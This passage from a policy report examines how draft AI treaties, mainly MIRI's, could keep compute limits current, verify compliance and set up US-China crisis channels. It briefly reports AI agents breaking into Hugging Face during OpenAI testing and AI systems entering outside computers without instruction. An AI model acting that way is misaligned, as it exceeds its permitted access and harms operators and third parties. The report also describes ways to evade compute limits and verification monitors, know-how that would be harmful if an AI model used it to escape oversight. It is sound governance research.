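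The table starts from a model that takes 10²⁶ operations to train today. The last column gives the time until someone could train an equally capable model within 10²⁴ operations, the limit in both MIRI drafts.

| Yearly fall in operations needed | Source of the figure | Operations needed after two years | Time until the run fits under 10²⁴ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.2-fold | Small-scale experiments, extrapolated | 2.0 × 10²⁵ | 5.7 years |
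| 3-fold | Ho and colleagues | 1.1 × 10²⁵ | 4.2 years |
| 10-fold | Epoch AI's best guess | 10²⁴ | 2 years |
| 20-fold | MIRI's expectation | 2.5 × 10²³ | 1.5 years |
| 60-fold | MIRI's high figure | 2.8 × 10²² | 1.1 years |

The 2.2-fold figure comes from *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), which compared models trained with old and new methods. It found that most of the gains came from a few innovations that help more in larger training runs. At 10¹⁶ operations, a decade of progress may have been worth only a factor of 20, compared with the 22,000 implied by Ho and colleagues' rate. If the same holds nearer the treaty limits, developers confined to small runs would benefit less from new methods, and the limits would go out of date more slowly than the table suggests. But 10¹⁶ is a hundred million times smaller than 10²⁴, and Epoch AI points out that the annual rate for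 large runs depends on extrapolating across five orders of magnitude.

MIRI's draft agreement set its training limit at 10²⁴ operations, about a third of what it had taken to train DeepSeek-V3, a model near the state of the art in August 2025. If training efficiency improved threefold each year, a model as good as DeepSeek-V3 could be trained within the limit by about August 2026. MIRI's *Summary* (2026), published that May, kept the same limits. Such a model is hardly a threat to humanity, so the limit is still cautious, but less so than when it was chosen. The draft's research restrictions are meant to slow these efficiency improvements, but they would start only once governments had signed.

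The limit on clusters outside monitored facilities, 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, also becomes outdated. Scher and colleagues say inspectors would have to lower it threefold every year to keep the same assurance. According to MIRI, one H100 has 3 to 10 times the capacity of most home computers, so 16 of them match roughly 50 to 160 home computers. If the limit fell threefold each year, it would reach the capacity of a single home computer in about four years. If it fell tenfold each year, it would take about two. Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone could monitor home computers, and think it would be wrong to try.

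Fixed thresholds can also cover too many models. Budgets grow along with efficiency, and *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) projects that 165 models will exceed 10²⁵ operations by the end of 2028, and 81 will exceed 10²⁶. If a fixed threshold triggered reporting requirements, regulators would have to supervise many models that are no longer near the frontier. The threshold for reporting may therefore have to rise while the threshold for a prohibition has to fall, so a draft should not use one number for both.

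### What a training total leaves out

Updating a compute threshold does not help if it measures the wrong thing. Developers can now improve a model's answers by letting it compute for longer during use, which adds nothing to the training total. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) gives this as one of two reasons pre-training compute became a poor guide. The other is reinforcement learning, a later stage of training in which the model learns from rewards. The MIRI drafts count reinforcement learning as training but do not limit computing during use. Scher and colleagues admit that their plan relies heavily on current methods of building AI and that "the technical situation could deteriorate if action is deferred".

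Developers can also stay under a compute limit through distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger "teacher" model. Epoch AI cites DistilBERT, an early language model that kept 97 per cent of its teacher's abilities with 3 per cent of the teacher's training compute. At that ratio, copying a model trained with 10²⁵ operations would take 3 × 10²³, well below the MIRI limit, although a ratio from one small model may not apply to large ones. Fine-tuning, which adapts a finished model to a task, typically needs less than 1 per cent of the original training compute, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026).

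Developers could also spread a forbidden run over many small sites. A hundred clusters of 16 H100s could in principle do in a week what one cluster would do in two years, though slow connections between the sites would waste much of that capacity. Both drafts prohibit this by treating chips that work together as a single cluster, so the hard part is detecting it. The version by Scher and colleagues also caps a cluster's total memory, which makes distributed training harder. The earlier draft, in *If Anyone Builds It*, has no such cap. The drafters found and closed this gap within months of writing it.

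Two proposals from November 2026 would replace the training total with another measure. OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* suggests that developers use perplexity to compare models and agree on safety standards. Perplexity is a score for how well a model predicts the next piece of text, and lower is better. On OpenAI's logarithmic scale, GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, and strong abilities in hacking and mathematics appeared below 0.8. Since perplexity measures what training achieved, a limit on it would not loosen as training became more efficient. But perplexity covers only pre-training. thezvi observes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 scored much the same, although almost three years of progress separated them. Companies also divide text into pieces differently, which makes their scores hard to compare. A treaty would need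 a common test text that no developer had trained on.

In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) propose that companies disclose, perhaps every two weeks, what share of their computing goes into making models more capable, and that auditors check the figures. They concede that this work is hard to define precisely. A cap on the share would also let a company do more research in total each time it bought more chips.

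Neither measure existed as a serious proposal when MIRI published its drafts. Anyone maintaining a draft therefore has to periodically reconsider the measure as well as its value, as *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) recommends for thresholds in general.

### When politics or the evidence moves

A draft agreement can become politically awkward even if the technology hasn't changed. Both MIRI drafts prohibit "artificial superintelligence", which they define as AI able to destroy humanity. Since 2026 the US administration has used "super intelligence" as its name for AI in general, so an American official might now read the title as a ban on the whole industry. Drafters could quickly replace the term if they noticed the problem before the text reached a minister.

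Changes in who holds power or who makes the chips take longer to deal with. Both drafts rely on a supply chain in which Nvidia designs most AI chips and TSMC makes them in Taiwan, using machines that only the Dutch company ASML produces. If China builds its own supply chain, inspectors will have more factories to cover and Beijing will have less to gain from an agreement. Companies' legal positions also change. According to thezvi, Anthropic's stock-market listing put it in a restricted period until 14 December 2026, which may have kept it from matching OpenAI's disclosure. A disclosure duty written for private start-ups would need an exemption from securities rules, or at least a lawyer's opinion on them, once those companies are listed.

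New evidence can also make the reason for a draft out of date. The MIRI texts assume that the danger comes from training ever larger models, but OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face while the company was testing a model it had already trained. A cap on training would have prevented the break-in only if it had stopped that model from being trained at all. When Anthropic held back its Mythos model in the spring of 2026 because of its hacking ability, the pressing question became who should have access to such a model. UN Today, a magazine for the UN community, concluded from this that frameworks built now will need rebuilding within years, and it called for explicit review cycles. Drafters find this kind of outdatedness the hardest to notice because they chose their subject out of conviction.

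### Four ways to let a text change

For decades, treaties have included procedures for keeping up with changing technology, and drafters of AI agreements can copy them. All of these procedures keep the general duty in the main text, which is hard to change, and put the technical detail where it is easier to change.

**Annexes with a simpler vote.** Under the Montreal Protocol, governments can tighten the limits on a chemical already listed through an "adjustment", which binds every party without ratification. Adding a chemical requires an amendment, which binds only the countries that ratify it. Governments did both in London in June 1990. The adjustments took effect in March 1991 and the amendment in August 1992.

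The Chemical Weapons Convention lists chemicals that members must declare and open to inspection. In March 2018 someone used a Novichok nerve agent, which was not listed, to poison a former Russian spy in the English city of Salisbury. In October the United States, Canada and the Netherlands proposed adding two families of such agents. Member states approved that proposal and a parallel Russian one in November 2019, and the changes took effect in June 2020, twenty months after the first proposal. This was the first revision of the lists since the convention came into force in 1997. The delay mattered less than it might have, because the convention bans any toxic chemical used as a weapon, listed or not.

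Under the 1960 convention on safety at sea, an amendment took effect only after two-thirds of the parties had accepted it, and none of the amendments adopted between 1966 and 1973 reached that threshold. The 1974 convention uses tacit acceptance instead, under which an amendment takes effect on a set date unless more than a third of the parties, or parties with half the world's merchant tonnage, object. After the September 11 attacks, governments used this procedure for a security code for ships and ports, which they adopted in December 2002 and which took effect in July 2004. But the 1974 convention itself did not take effect until 1980, so it is much easier to include such a clause in a treaty from the start than to add it later.

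An expiry date forces the parties to a treaty to decide whether to extend it, but it also lets a limit lapse if rivals cannot agree. The Non-Proliferation Treaty had an initial term of 25 years, and its parties extended it indefinitely in 1995. New START, the 2010 treaty on American and Russian nuclear weapons, had a term of ten years with one possible extension of five. The two governments agreed on the extension two days before the treaty would have lapsed. For an AI agreement, it would be safer for the numerical limit to expire while the treaty stays in force.

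**Delegation to a technical body.** The power to change a threshold quickly does little to keep it up to date if nobody is required to use it. The EU's AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses systemic risk. The European Commission can change this figure without a full vote of Parliament, according to *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025), but it has been slow to do so. In July 2025, *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported that France and Germany were pressing for a higher threshold and that the Commission had promised to brief governments that September. In April 2026, *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported that the Commission had still not committed to an update, though the figure dated from 2023 and tens of models were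 about to pass it.

Both MIRI drafts also delegate, letting the agency's head change a limit immediately for thirty days. In the version by Scher and colleagues, the change then lapses unless the United States and China both approve it. If better algorithms made a lower limit necessary and either country withheld approval, the looser limit would return. One remedy, based on the shipping convention, would be to lower the limit by a fixed factor every year unless both governments agreed to stop the reduction. They might refuse to sign such a clause. It would also have to specify a rate, and plausible rates differ widely, so the clause might instead set the limit each year at the number of operations the agency finds sufficient to match a named model.

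### A maintenance routine

These procedures work only after governments have adopted a text. Until then, the people who wrote it have to keep it current, and MIRI's *New Report* describes its agreement as ongoing work. The routine below would suit a full draft that includes limits. The staff times are rough guesses.

| What to check | How often | Who | Staff time a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Numbers: which models each threshold covers, and the cheapest run that now matches a reference model | Every six months | A technical analyst | 1 month |
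| Definitions: new ways of training or using models that escape them | Every six months | The analyst and a lawyer | 1 month |
| Politics: terms, parties, national laws, officials' objections | Yearly, and after a change of government in a main party | Someone with contacts in each capital | 1 month |
| Risk: whether the text would have helped in the past year's worst incidents | Yearly | Reviewers who did not write it | 1 month |
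| New dated edition, with a list of changes, in English and Chinese | Yearly | The lead drafter and a translator | 2 months |

That comes to six months of work a year, which would cost about $100,000 if one specialist costs $200,000 a year, including overheads. A one-page notification module might need a week.

Six months is a sensible interval for reviewing the numbers, because Epoch AI's best guess is that the operations needed to reach a given capability fall about threefold in that time. The older estimate was a threefold fall in a year. To check the numbers, the analyst can look for models that match an earlier one with less computing, a method that *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) uses to test its statistical estimates. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) says that the rules for counting operations need regular updates as well as the thresholds.

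Each edition should keep its figures in a dated annex, with the reasoning beside them and a date after which they should be rechecked before use. Scher and colleagues say that a real agreement would probably leave such figures out of the main text, and that they kept theirs in to make the draft concrete. That is reasonable for a proposal meant to persuade, but a minister's adviser who finds the document three years later may copy a figure without reading the notes.

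### Whether an old draft does harm

Some critics think outdated drafts are worse than none, because hurried negotiators will adopt whatever measure is already on paper. The researcher Sara Hooker, quoted in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, calls hard-coded compute thresholds "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk". The EU's experience partly supports her view, since a compute threshold from 2023 still determined in 2026 which models faced extra duties. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) goes further and argues that even a threshold updated as the technology changes keeps regulators focused on individual models rather than on the companies that build them, where their attention belongs.

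Limits in a draft agreement can become outdated, and the best protection is to withdraw a draft that nobody is maintaining. But a compute threshold has advantages that most of its critics' alternatives lack, because regulators can estimate compute before training starts and argue less about what it means. In a crisis, negotiators may find it easier to correct an outdated threshold that everyone understands than a better measure that nobody has tried.

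Advocates can also reply that much of a useful draft contains no numbers. Duties to notify and consult go out of date slowly because they concern what governments do for one another. Governments still use the 1986 nuclear notification convention, and the IAEA keeps the working details in a manual that it can revise without ratification. Inspection provisions go out of date sooner. A right to visit a site within 24 hours would stay useful for decades, but inspectors have to know what to look for, and if dangerous training came to need only a few dozen chips, there would be too many sites to visit.

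Even a notification duty has a threshold that can become outdated. The module in the previous section requires a warning whenever an AI system enters outside computers without its operator's instruction. California's attorney general had counted 80 incidents by November 2026. If such intrusions happened every week, governments would either send one another too many notices to handle or quietly stop sending them. The yearly review of that clause would then have to raise the threshold, perhaps to intrusions that reach a government system or an essential service.

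## Getting verification ready in advance

Diplomats agreed on the Chernobyl texts in less than four weeks, but building equipment that lets one rival see what another's computers are doing would take longer. Engineers have to design it, each side has to try to break it, factories have to make it in quantity and inspectors have to install it. Verification therefore takes longer to prepare than anything else on the list, and it may limit what governments can agree on in a crisis. According to *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026), governments left underground nuclear tests, which they could not reliably detect, out of the 1963 ban, and an international group of scientists later spent two decades developing and testing methods for a treaty that would cover them.

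The lead time also depends on how much the parties let each other see. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024), a survey from MIRI, points out that access can often replace technology. An inspector who may read the code running on a chip needs no new equipment, whereas a device that checks the code without revealing it may take years to develop. A frightened government could get verification sooner by giving up more secrecy, and most preparation in this field aims to reduce how much it would have to give up.

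### What inspectors have to find out

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the research organisation RAND, divides the verification problem into four questions.

1. Did the declared training runs and other uses of AI chips happen as the operator described them?
2. Did the models, data and code in those declarations comply with the rules?
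3. Do the declarations account for everything the known data centres did?
4. Does anyone have a hidden data centre, or a large scattered collection of chips?

They consider only uses that occupy thousands of chips for months, and do not address whether a rule that inspectors can check would reduce the danger.

The third question is much harder to answer if the agreement sets a lower limit. A site with 10,000 H100 chips can perform up to 7.7 × 10²⁵ operations in 90 days. To rule out one secret run of 10²⁵ operations, inspectors would have to account for about 87 per cent of the chips' time. For the MIRI drafts' limit of 10²⁴, they would have to account for nearly 99 per cent.

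### Finding the chips

A chip register is a list of who owns which AI chips and where they are. New chips are easy to add because fewer than 20 factories make the most advanced ones, and the makers know their customers. The millions of chips already sold are harder to register because no central body had tracked them when Scher and Thiergart wrote. Under the draft in If Anyone Builds It, governments would submit serial numbers and locations within 120 days and update them every 90 days. They would give 14 days' notice before moving any chips. They would also count broken chips as working until inspectors had certified their destruction, so that operators couldn't report chips as scrapped and keep using them. Smuggling and governments that never declare part of their old stock are bigger worries.

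The US government has its own reasons to build some of these verification tools. In *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, Avellar and Grunewald (2026) look for methods that could be in place in about a year to check whether exported American chips stay where the licence allows, whether the buyers are legitimate and whether anyone uses the chips for prohibited purposes. They add that the same methods could help monitor an international agreement. However, the Chinese government may not welcome a treaty's chip register that began as a way to keep chips out of China.

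Timing a chip's replies could also show roughly where it is. A server at a known location sends the chip a signal and measures how long the reply takes. Signals in optical fibre cover about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a reply within 10 milliseconds puts the chip at most about 1,000 kilometres away. The chip has to sign its reply with a secret key, and anyone who extracts that key can make another device answer in its place. Some chips, including the H100, already have such keys, but Scher and Thiergart doubt that the keys would withstand a capable state with physical access to the chip. They estimate that a version rivals could trust would take two to four years to develop. Satellite positioning would be less useful because its signals are easy to fake.

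Inspectors can check data centres using existing methods. They count the chips, compare a random sample with the register, and install cameras and guarded gates so that nobody can swap chips between visits. Governments have done similar work for decades, and the Alva Myrdal Centre (2026) at Uppsala University has studied 99 compliance mechanisms from 33 arms control treaties to see what an AI treaty could borrow. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight published proposals for AI agreements, of which seven rely on inspectors at the site and four rely on special devices inside or beside the chips. However, counting the chips in a building doesn't show inspectors what the chips are computing.

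Intelligence agencies can look for hidden sites using satellite pictures, heat images, electricity records, purchases, intercepted messages and spies. They need nobody's permission, and the chance of discovery discourages false declarations. Small sites are harder to find. A thousand H100s draw a little over one megawatt, and Scher and Thiergart cite a 2023 estimate that about 500 data centres worldwide were larger than ten megawatts. From above, a data centre full of AI chips looks like any other. Scher and Thiergart think agencies might find a secret site with more than 50,000 chips, but they prefer tracking chips from the factory to searching for buildings. At full capacity, a hidden site of 1,000 H100s would need over three years to perform 10²⁶ operations, but only 12 days to perform 10²⁴.

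Staff may reveal a secret project before satellites do, because training an advanced model takes a skilled team. Baker and colleagues consider whistleblower programmes close to ready because they need no new technology, and interviews nearly as simple. Both methods depend on how many people know about the violation and how loyal they are. A government that had decided to cheat would choose its staff carefully and could treat a leak as treason, so these methods are a weaker check on China than on an American company. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, a report from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025) value personnel as a second line of evidence that governments can set up quickly, but they would not rest an agreement on personnel alone.

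### Working out what the chips are doing

The simplest way to show that a chip is not training a forbidden model is to switch it off, which rival inspectors could confirm with power meters. *The Closing Window* (2026) treats this as a last resort for states that do not trust the monitoring, because it also ends every useful service the chips provide. It is still worth including in a plan, since governments could shut the chips down within weeks and keep them off while they negotiated a less disruptive arrangement.

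If the chips stay on, inspectors have to distinguish training from inference, which is running a finished model to answer users. The two tend to use a chip's capacity differently, and this shows in its power consumption. A cheat could disguise training by running it less efficiently. Scher and Thiergart suggest that this might slow it by around 20 per cent, which a determined state would accept. They propose that an inspector read the code once, while the operator runs its ordinary approved work, and record the pattern of power use. After that, the inspector needs only the power readings, and asks to see code again if the pattern changes. They estimate that this method is less than two years away.

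Engineers have begun to test the idea. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) uses measurements of the electric current that an Nvidia H200 draws during training, inference and work unrelated to AI, including training hidden inside what the operator had declared as inference. Hidden training is the right kind of cheating to test for, but the experiment used one chip and sensors that the experimenter controlled. It doesn't show whether the method would work in a data center with thousands of chips and an operator who has a reason to interfere.

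Inspectors could instead restrict how fast chips communicate. Large training runs use thousands of chips that constantly exchange updates to the model, while running a trained model on text only requires sending words in and out. If operators divided a data centre into groups of, say, 128 chips, with fast links inside each group and very slow ones between groups, they could still serve text but could not efficiently combine the groups for training. Scher and Thiergart think this could be done in under a year with existing network equipment, cameras and inspections, without anyone reading code. The limits would hinder permitted work with images and video, and better methods for training over slow links could defeat them.

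Group size also matters more than the proposal suggests. A group of 128 H100s working alone could reach 10²⁴ operations in about three months, but would need 25 years to reach 10²⁶. Bandwidth limits could therefore enforce a freeze on the largest runs, but not the ceiling in the MIRI drafts unless the groups were much smaller.

Replaying part of a training run gives stronger evidence. The operator records the run's code, data and settings, and regularly saves copies of the partly trained model. Inspectors pick stretches of the run at random, repeat the computation from the saved copy at the start of each, and check whether the result matches the next copy. If 5 per cent of the declared stretches are false and inspectors replay 60, they have about a 95 per cent chance of picking at least one false stretch. Replaying the sample takes far less computing than the original run.

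A successful replay shows that the declared work is real, but it does not show that the chips did nothing else. To check that, inspectors add up the declared work and compare it with what the chips could have done in the time. The two figures can differ even when the operator is honest, because developers often make chips repeat calculations to save memory. A run of 10²⁵ operations on paper may have taken 1.5 × 10²⁵ in practice, and a cheat could hide other work in the difference. Operators could also invent code and data to pass the check. Baker and colleagues list both as open research problems, and Scher and Thiergart give a range of one to five years for replay.

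Verifying rules on research requires closer inspection. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) suggests that developers submit all the code for monitored training runs to inspectors, who would look for new methods that the agreement forbids. Inspectors might also check the training data, for example by running software that detects AI-written text if the agreement restricted its use. These checks would not catch a researcher who worked out a better method on paper and kept it for later.

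### Devices that both sides would have to trust

The replay would reveal an operator's most valuable secrets, so several proposals place it in a neutral data centre that both countries build and guard. In the scheme Harack and colleagues describe, the operator's equipment first produces a cryptographic commitment for each piece of code and data. The commitment is a short string that fixes the piece's content without revealing it. Later the operator sends the encrypted data to the neutral centre, where computers confirm that the data match the commitments, run the agreed tests and release only the result.

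The commitments have to come from equipment that the operator cannot alter, and there are two main candidates. The first is "confidential computing", a feature of some leading AI chips that lets a chip work on data outsiders cannot read and sign a statement of which program it ran. Using it would be quick, but it requires trust in the chip's maker, and nobody can check the whole structure of an advanced chip without destroying it. The second is to add new features to chips. That would take several years, and it would then take over a year for the new chips to make up most of the world's computing power.

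Separate verification devices can use older, simpler chips that rivals could make together. For instance, a tap on the network cables would record the traffic between machines. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a gateway that would carry all of a cluster's traffic, so that inspectors could later check the operator's account against that traffic. The design is only schematic so far, and it would show nothing about sites unknown to inspectors.

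A more ambitious device is the flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or FlexHEG. Engineers would put a small secure processor next to the AI chip and seal both in an enclosure that ruins the chip if opened. The processor could log what the chip does, limit which other chips it works with, or stop it when a licence from an international body runs out. Governments could change the rules later by updating the processor. If the seal held, inspectors might not need to know where the chip was. The seal and the processor are the weak points, since one side might secretly build in a way to bypass them.

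The surveys disagree about how long such devices would take. Harack and colleagues say engineers could design, build and deploy separate devices in perhaps several months of focused work. Scher and Thiergart estimate two to five years for FlexHEGs. The shorter estimate probably applies to a narrow device built in small numbers, because Harack and colleagues also say the difficulty, cost and time of deploying their network scheme at scale are unknown.

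Prototypes exist, according to their developers. *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* describes a pilot system being built by Amodo, a hardware engineering firm, that recomputes declared work on a rack of H200s and uses network taps. Lucid Computing, a start-up, says it runs a test site with racks of H100 servers, where a government-funded team tries to defeat the mechanisms and publishes its failures as well as its successes. Lucid's arrangement is more valuable to a future negotiator, who will need to know how a device fails. Both projects still use only a few racks, nearly two years after Scher and Thiergart made their estimates.

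### What would be ready, and for which agreement

No survey uses six months as a category, so the choice of methods for the middle rows of the table is a judgement. These methods need little or no new technology, and according to the sources they should take less than a year. The last column, which shows the most demanding agreement each method could help support, is also a judgement.

| Ready | Method | Lead time and source | Agreement it could support |
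|---|---|---|---|
| At once | Satellites and other intelligence | Already in use; under 1 year to adapt (Scher and Thiergart) | Duty to notify incidents |
| At once | Whistleblower programmes, interviews | Relatively little preparation (Baker and colleagues) | Duty to notify incidents |
| At once | Visits to declared sites | Deployable now (*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*) | Emergency shutdown of named sites |
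| About six months | Chip register, counts and cameras | Under 1 year (Scher and Thiergart); 120 days for the register (If Anyone Builds It) | Exchange of chip inventories |
| About six months | Bandwidth limits between groups of chips | Under 1 year (Scher and Thiergart) | Temporary freeze on the largest training runs |
| About six months | Simple network devices, in small numbers | Several months (Harack and colleagues) | Trial inspections at a few sites |
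| A year or more | Checks on exported chips | About 1 year (Avellar and Grunewald) | Non-proliferation rules |
| A year or more | Power patterns recorded with brief code access | Under 2 years (Scher and Thiergart) | Freeze that lets approved work continue |
| A year or more | Location replies from chips | 2 to 4 years (Scher and Thiergart) | Non-proliferation rules |
| A year or more | Replay of training runs | 1 to 5 years (Scher and Thiergart) | Lasting limits on training; required tests before release |
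| A year or more | Sealed devices beside chips | 2 to 5 years (Scher and Thiergart) | Lasting limits with little exposure of secrets |

Scher and Thiergart say they have low confidence in most of their figures. They assume political will like that of the United States after September 11, and thousands of people available to do the installation. After a milder shock, everything would likely take longer.

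Other surveys found the same division. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* sorts 20 mechanisms by readiness and finds that most of the ready ones serve monitoring or administration. The ones a treaty would most need, such as meters on chips and proof of what a run did, are still in research. Harack and colleagues assess whole agreements instead of methods. They think states could already verify a pooled research project, but would need five years of serious effort before they could verify rules on what data centres compute. They are less sure about joint systems for detecting AI emergencies, which might be verifiable by then, and they expect detailed rules on AI weapons to remain very hard to check.

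A crisis in the next year could produce a promise to notify, an exchange of inventories and perhaps a short freeze. Governments that wanted lasting limits would have to either agree to them before they could verify them well or accept very intrusive inspections in the meantime.

### Whether crude methods are enough

UN Today calls verification "close to impossible" for a technology so difficult to define, measure and monitor, and sees more hope in shared risk categories, evaluation standards and incident reports. *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (Choussat and Khoja, 2026) argues that verification could work without any new technology. It proposes "whole-lab inspection", in which American and Chinese inspectors would work inside each other's leading AI companies, question staff, and read internal messages, code and records of computer use, most of which the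 companies already log for themselves. Inspectors could then enforce quite detailed rules, such as a ban on AI systems doing AI research on their own.

Choussat and Khoja expect the objection that inspectors would steal secrets. They reply that secrets leak anyway, because staff change employers, researchers publish, and both states can hack or bribe their way in. They add that American and Russian inspectors counted warheads in each other's bases for more than two decades. But inspectors reading a company's code would learn how to build its AI, while counting warheads does not teach anyone how to build one. The country in the lead would also give away more than it received. The same access would make sabotage easier, and Choussat and Khoja mention poisoned training data and attacks on chips as ways to slow a rival that refuses inspection.

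Daley explains why better technology may not end the argument over verification. A data centre is easier to see than a biological weapons laboratory, but the same cluster may serve customers, scientists and the armed forces. Information that shows compliance also shows how fast a country can mobilise its computers and where its bottlenecks are, so the inspected side restricts access. This leaves more doubt about compliance, which domestic opponents use to demand stricter checks, and those checks expose more. AI makes each step worse because it can draw inferences from data that looked harmless when the parties agreed to share it.

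He also thinks no instrument can settle how much verification is enough. Opponents of a complete nuclear test ban pointed out that a state could muffle an explosion in a large underground cavity. This was possible, but difficult and likely to leave other traces, and each side chose the assumptions that suited it. The same could happen with AI, since someone can always describe a further way to cheat. One possible standard, from Scher and Thiergart, is that verification should make a forbidden training run many times harder, for example by making it take over 100 times as long. They think weaker methods would still be useful in combination, but concede that no present method is likely to survive an attack by a superintelligent AI system.

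The crude methods look sufficient for a freeze of some months on very large runs, when both governments are frightened and any cheating has to be quick. "Close to impossible" is too strong for that case but nearer the truth for a low limit that has to last for years, because a cheating side has more time to hide chips or find ways round the sensors. Whole-lab inspection might cover such a limit too, but only for governments that feared AI more than they feared each other, and the incidents of 2026 did not bring either government to that point. Daley observes that an inspector who discovers a forbidden run after someone has copied the finished model has given no warning, so slow methods such as replay should be paired with faster ones.

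### What confidential checking would ask of the two governments

Confidential methods would reduce what each side reveals, but both would still have to take steps they have so far avoided. Each would have to declare its large clusters, let the other's engineers examine the hardware and accept monitoring afterwards, since one unrecorded cable could make the commitments worthless. Each would also have to send encrypted model weights to a building it did not control alone.

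For China, the neutral data centre partly answers the objection that Wilkinson and colleagues report, because no foreign official would read the weights. Beijing would still have to believe that the building was secure against American intelligence, and to trust signed statements from Nvidia chips even though the US government might be pressuring Nvidia. Washington would have the same problem with Huawei's chips. This mutual distrust is the best argument for separate devices that the two countries make together in older factories.

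The United States has more to lose from a leak while its companies lead, and it would need legal power to admit foreign inspectors to private property. Its agencies may also share commercial data centres, which could expose secret work to the monitors. Harack and colleagues recommend that governments keep AI facilities away from sensitive military equipment. Governments can do this without an agreement, and it costs much less before a data centre is built than afterwards. They also suggest studying containerised data centres, which inspectors could check before the armed forces moved them to undisclosed places.

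Daley wants testing to start now, in short cycles, with national or unofficial teams measuring what each device detects, what it leaks and how soon it gives a warning. He also wants the inspected side to check what the monitors collected and kept. The results would be more convincing if Chinese and American engineers had tried to break the same device, which they cannot do unless someone has already arranged for them to meet.

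## Building channels between governments and between experts

Contact between rivals matters even more in the first hours of a crisis than in testing verification devices, because a government has to find out what happened before it can decide what to propose. If AI agents escaped from an American company's test and entered the control systems of a Chinese power grid, officials in Beijing would see an intrusion from the United States. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* quotes the researcher Christopher LaRoche, who thinks it is unclear how either government would assure the other that such an incident was not a deliberate attack.

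### What a channel has to do

For an American official to reach someone and explain the accident, both governments would need to have named an office, a deputy for the night shift and a working language. The person who answers would also need permission to take the call, because officials who must consult their superiors before speaking to a foreigner may not pick up.

The Chinese official then has to know that the caller is genuine. AI can imitate voices, and anyone who wanted to cause trouble could call with a similar story. Codes solve this if the governments have exchanged and tested them beforehand.

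Next, the two sides need some facts that both accept. They can establish these more easily if they have already agreed on what counts as an incident and what evidence, such as server logs, would show that nobody ordered it. Translation can also cause confusion, because Chinese has one word, *anquan*, for both safety and security. The phrase "AI safety incident" could therefore suggest an accident to one reader and a hostile breach to another.

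The caller may also propose, for example, that China delay any response for twelve hours while American engineers send it the means to detect the agents. A duty officer cannot accept such a proposal, so the channel needs a quick way to reach someone who can.

The existing lines between Washington and Beijing are poorly suited to AI incidents, according to *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents*, which makes recommendations for a new one. Their staff lack the expertise to judge what an AI incident means, and the two governments have no shared definitions or procedures to fall back on. The Defense Telephone Link, which connects the two defence ministries, requires 48 hours' notice for a call, and the whole attack on Hugging Face lasted only about three days.

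### The line between Moscow and Washington

During the Cuban missile crisis, American officials needed about half a day to receive and decode one of Khrushchev's long messages. Near the end, both leaders broadcast their replies on the radio to save time. In June 1963 the two governments agreed to set up a direct link, which came into service on 30 August.

The hotline between Washington and Moscow carried written text by teleprinter, not telephone calls as in the films, because interpreters working at speed make mistakes and a written message gives its reader time to think. The main cable ran through London, Copenhagen, Stockholm and Helsinki, with a back-up radio link through Tangier. Each side wrote in its own language and encoded its messages with paper tapes that it had delivered to the other's capital. The tapes also showed that a message was genuine. Operators exchanged test messages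 every hour.

American and Soviet leaders first made serious use of the Washington–Moscow hotline in the Six-Day War of June 1967, when they exchanged about twenty messages. On 8 June Israeli forces attacked an American ship, the *Liberty*, and American carrier aircraft took off towards it. President Johnson told Moscow over the hotline that the aircraft were going only to help the ship, so that nobody there would mistake them for an attack on Egypt. Two days later the Soviet premier, Kosygin, used the hotline to threaten military action if Israel did not stop its advance into Syria, and Johnson moved his fleet closer. In December 1979 President Carter used it to protest against the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, and Brezhnev replied, falsely, that the Afghan government had asked for the troops.

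War on the Rocks, an American defence website, counts dozens of uses of the hotline over the Cold War and quotes Caspar Weinberger, Reagan's defence secretary, calling it "invaluable in major crises". Most of the evidence for its value is similar testimony from people who had reason to be proud of it, and we can't know how the 1967 crisis would have gone without it. The *Liberty* message is the best single case, because it contained a fact that the other side urgently needed and could partly check. In 1979 the hotline was just as fast, but it changed nothing because the two leaders had not misunderstood each other.

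### Calls that nobody answered

Washington and Beijing announced a secure line between their presidents in April 1998. Calls on it went unanswered after American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999 and after an American surveillance plane collided with a Chinese fighter near Hainan in 2001, according to *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents*. China left a defence link dating from 2008 unused during Nancy Pelosi's visit to Taiwan in 2022 and again in 2023, when a Chinese balloon crossed the United States. In 2015 Obama and Xi agreed on a hotline for cybercrime cases, but the ministerial talks that supported it lapsed after 2017.

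The silence partly reflects a difference of interest. International Crisis Group, which studies how to prevent wars, calls the existing mechanisms "imperfectly implemented" and says the two sides gain unequally from reducing risk. Washington wants encounters at sea and in the air to be safer. Beijing would prefer American ships and planes to stay away, and safety rules make it easier for them to come. A commentary in China-US Focus, a Hong Kong-based website, gives the Chinese view that America stresses managing a crisis after it starts, whereas China stresses not provoking one. On that view, a refusal to answer is a deliberate message that better equipment would not prevent.

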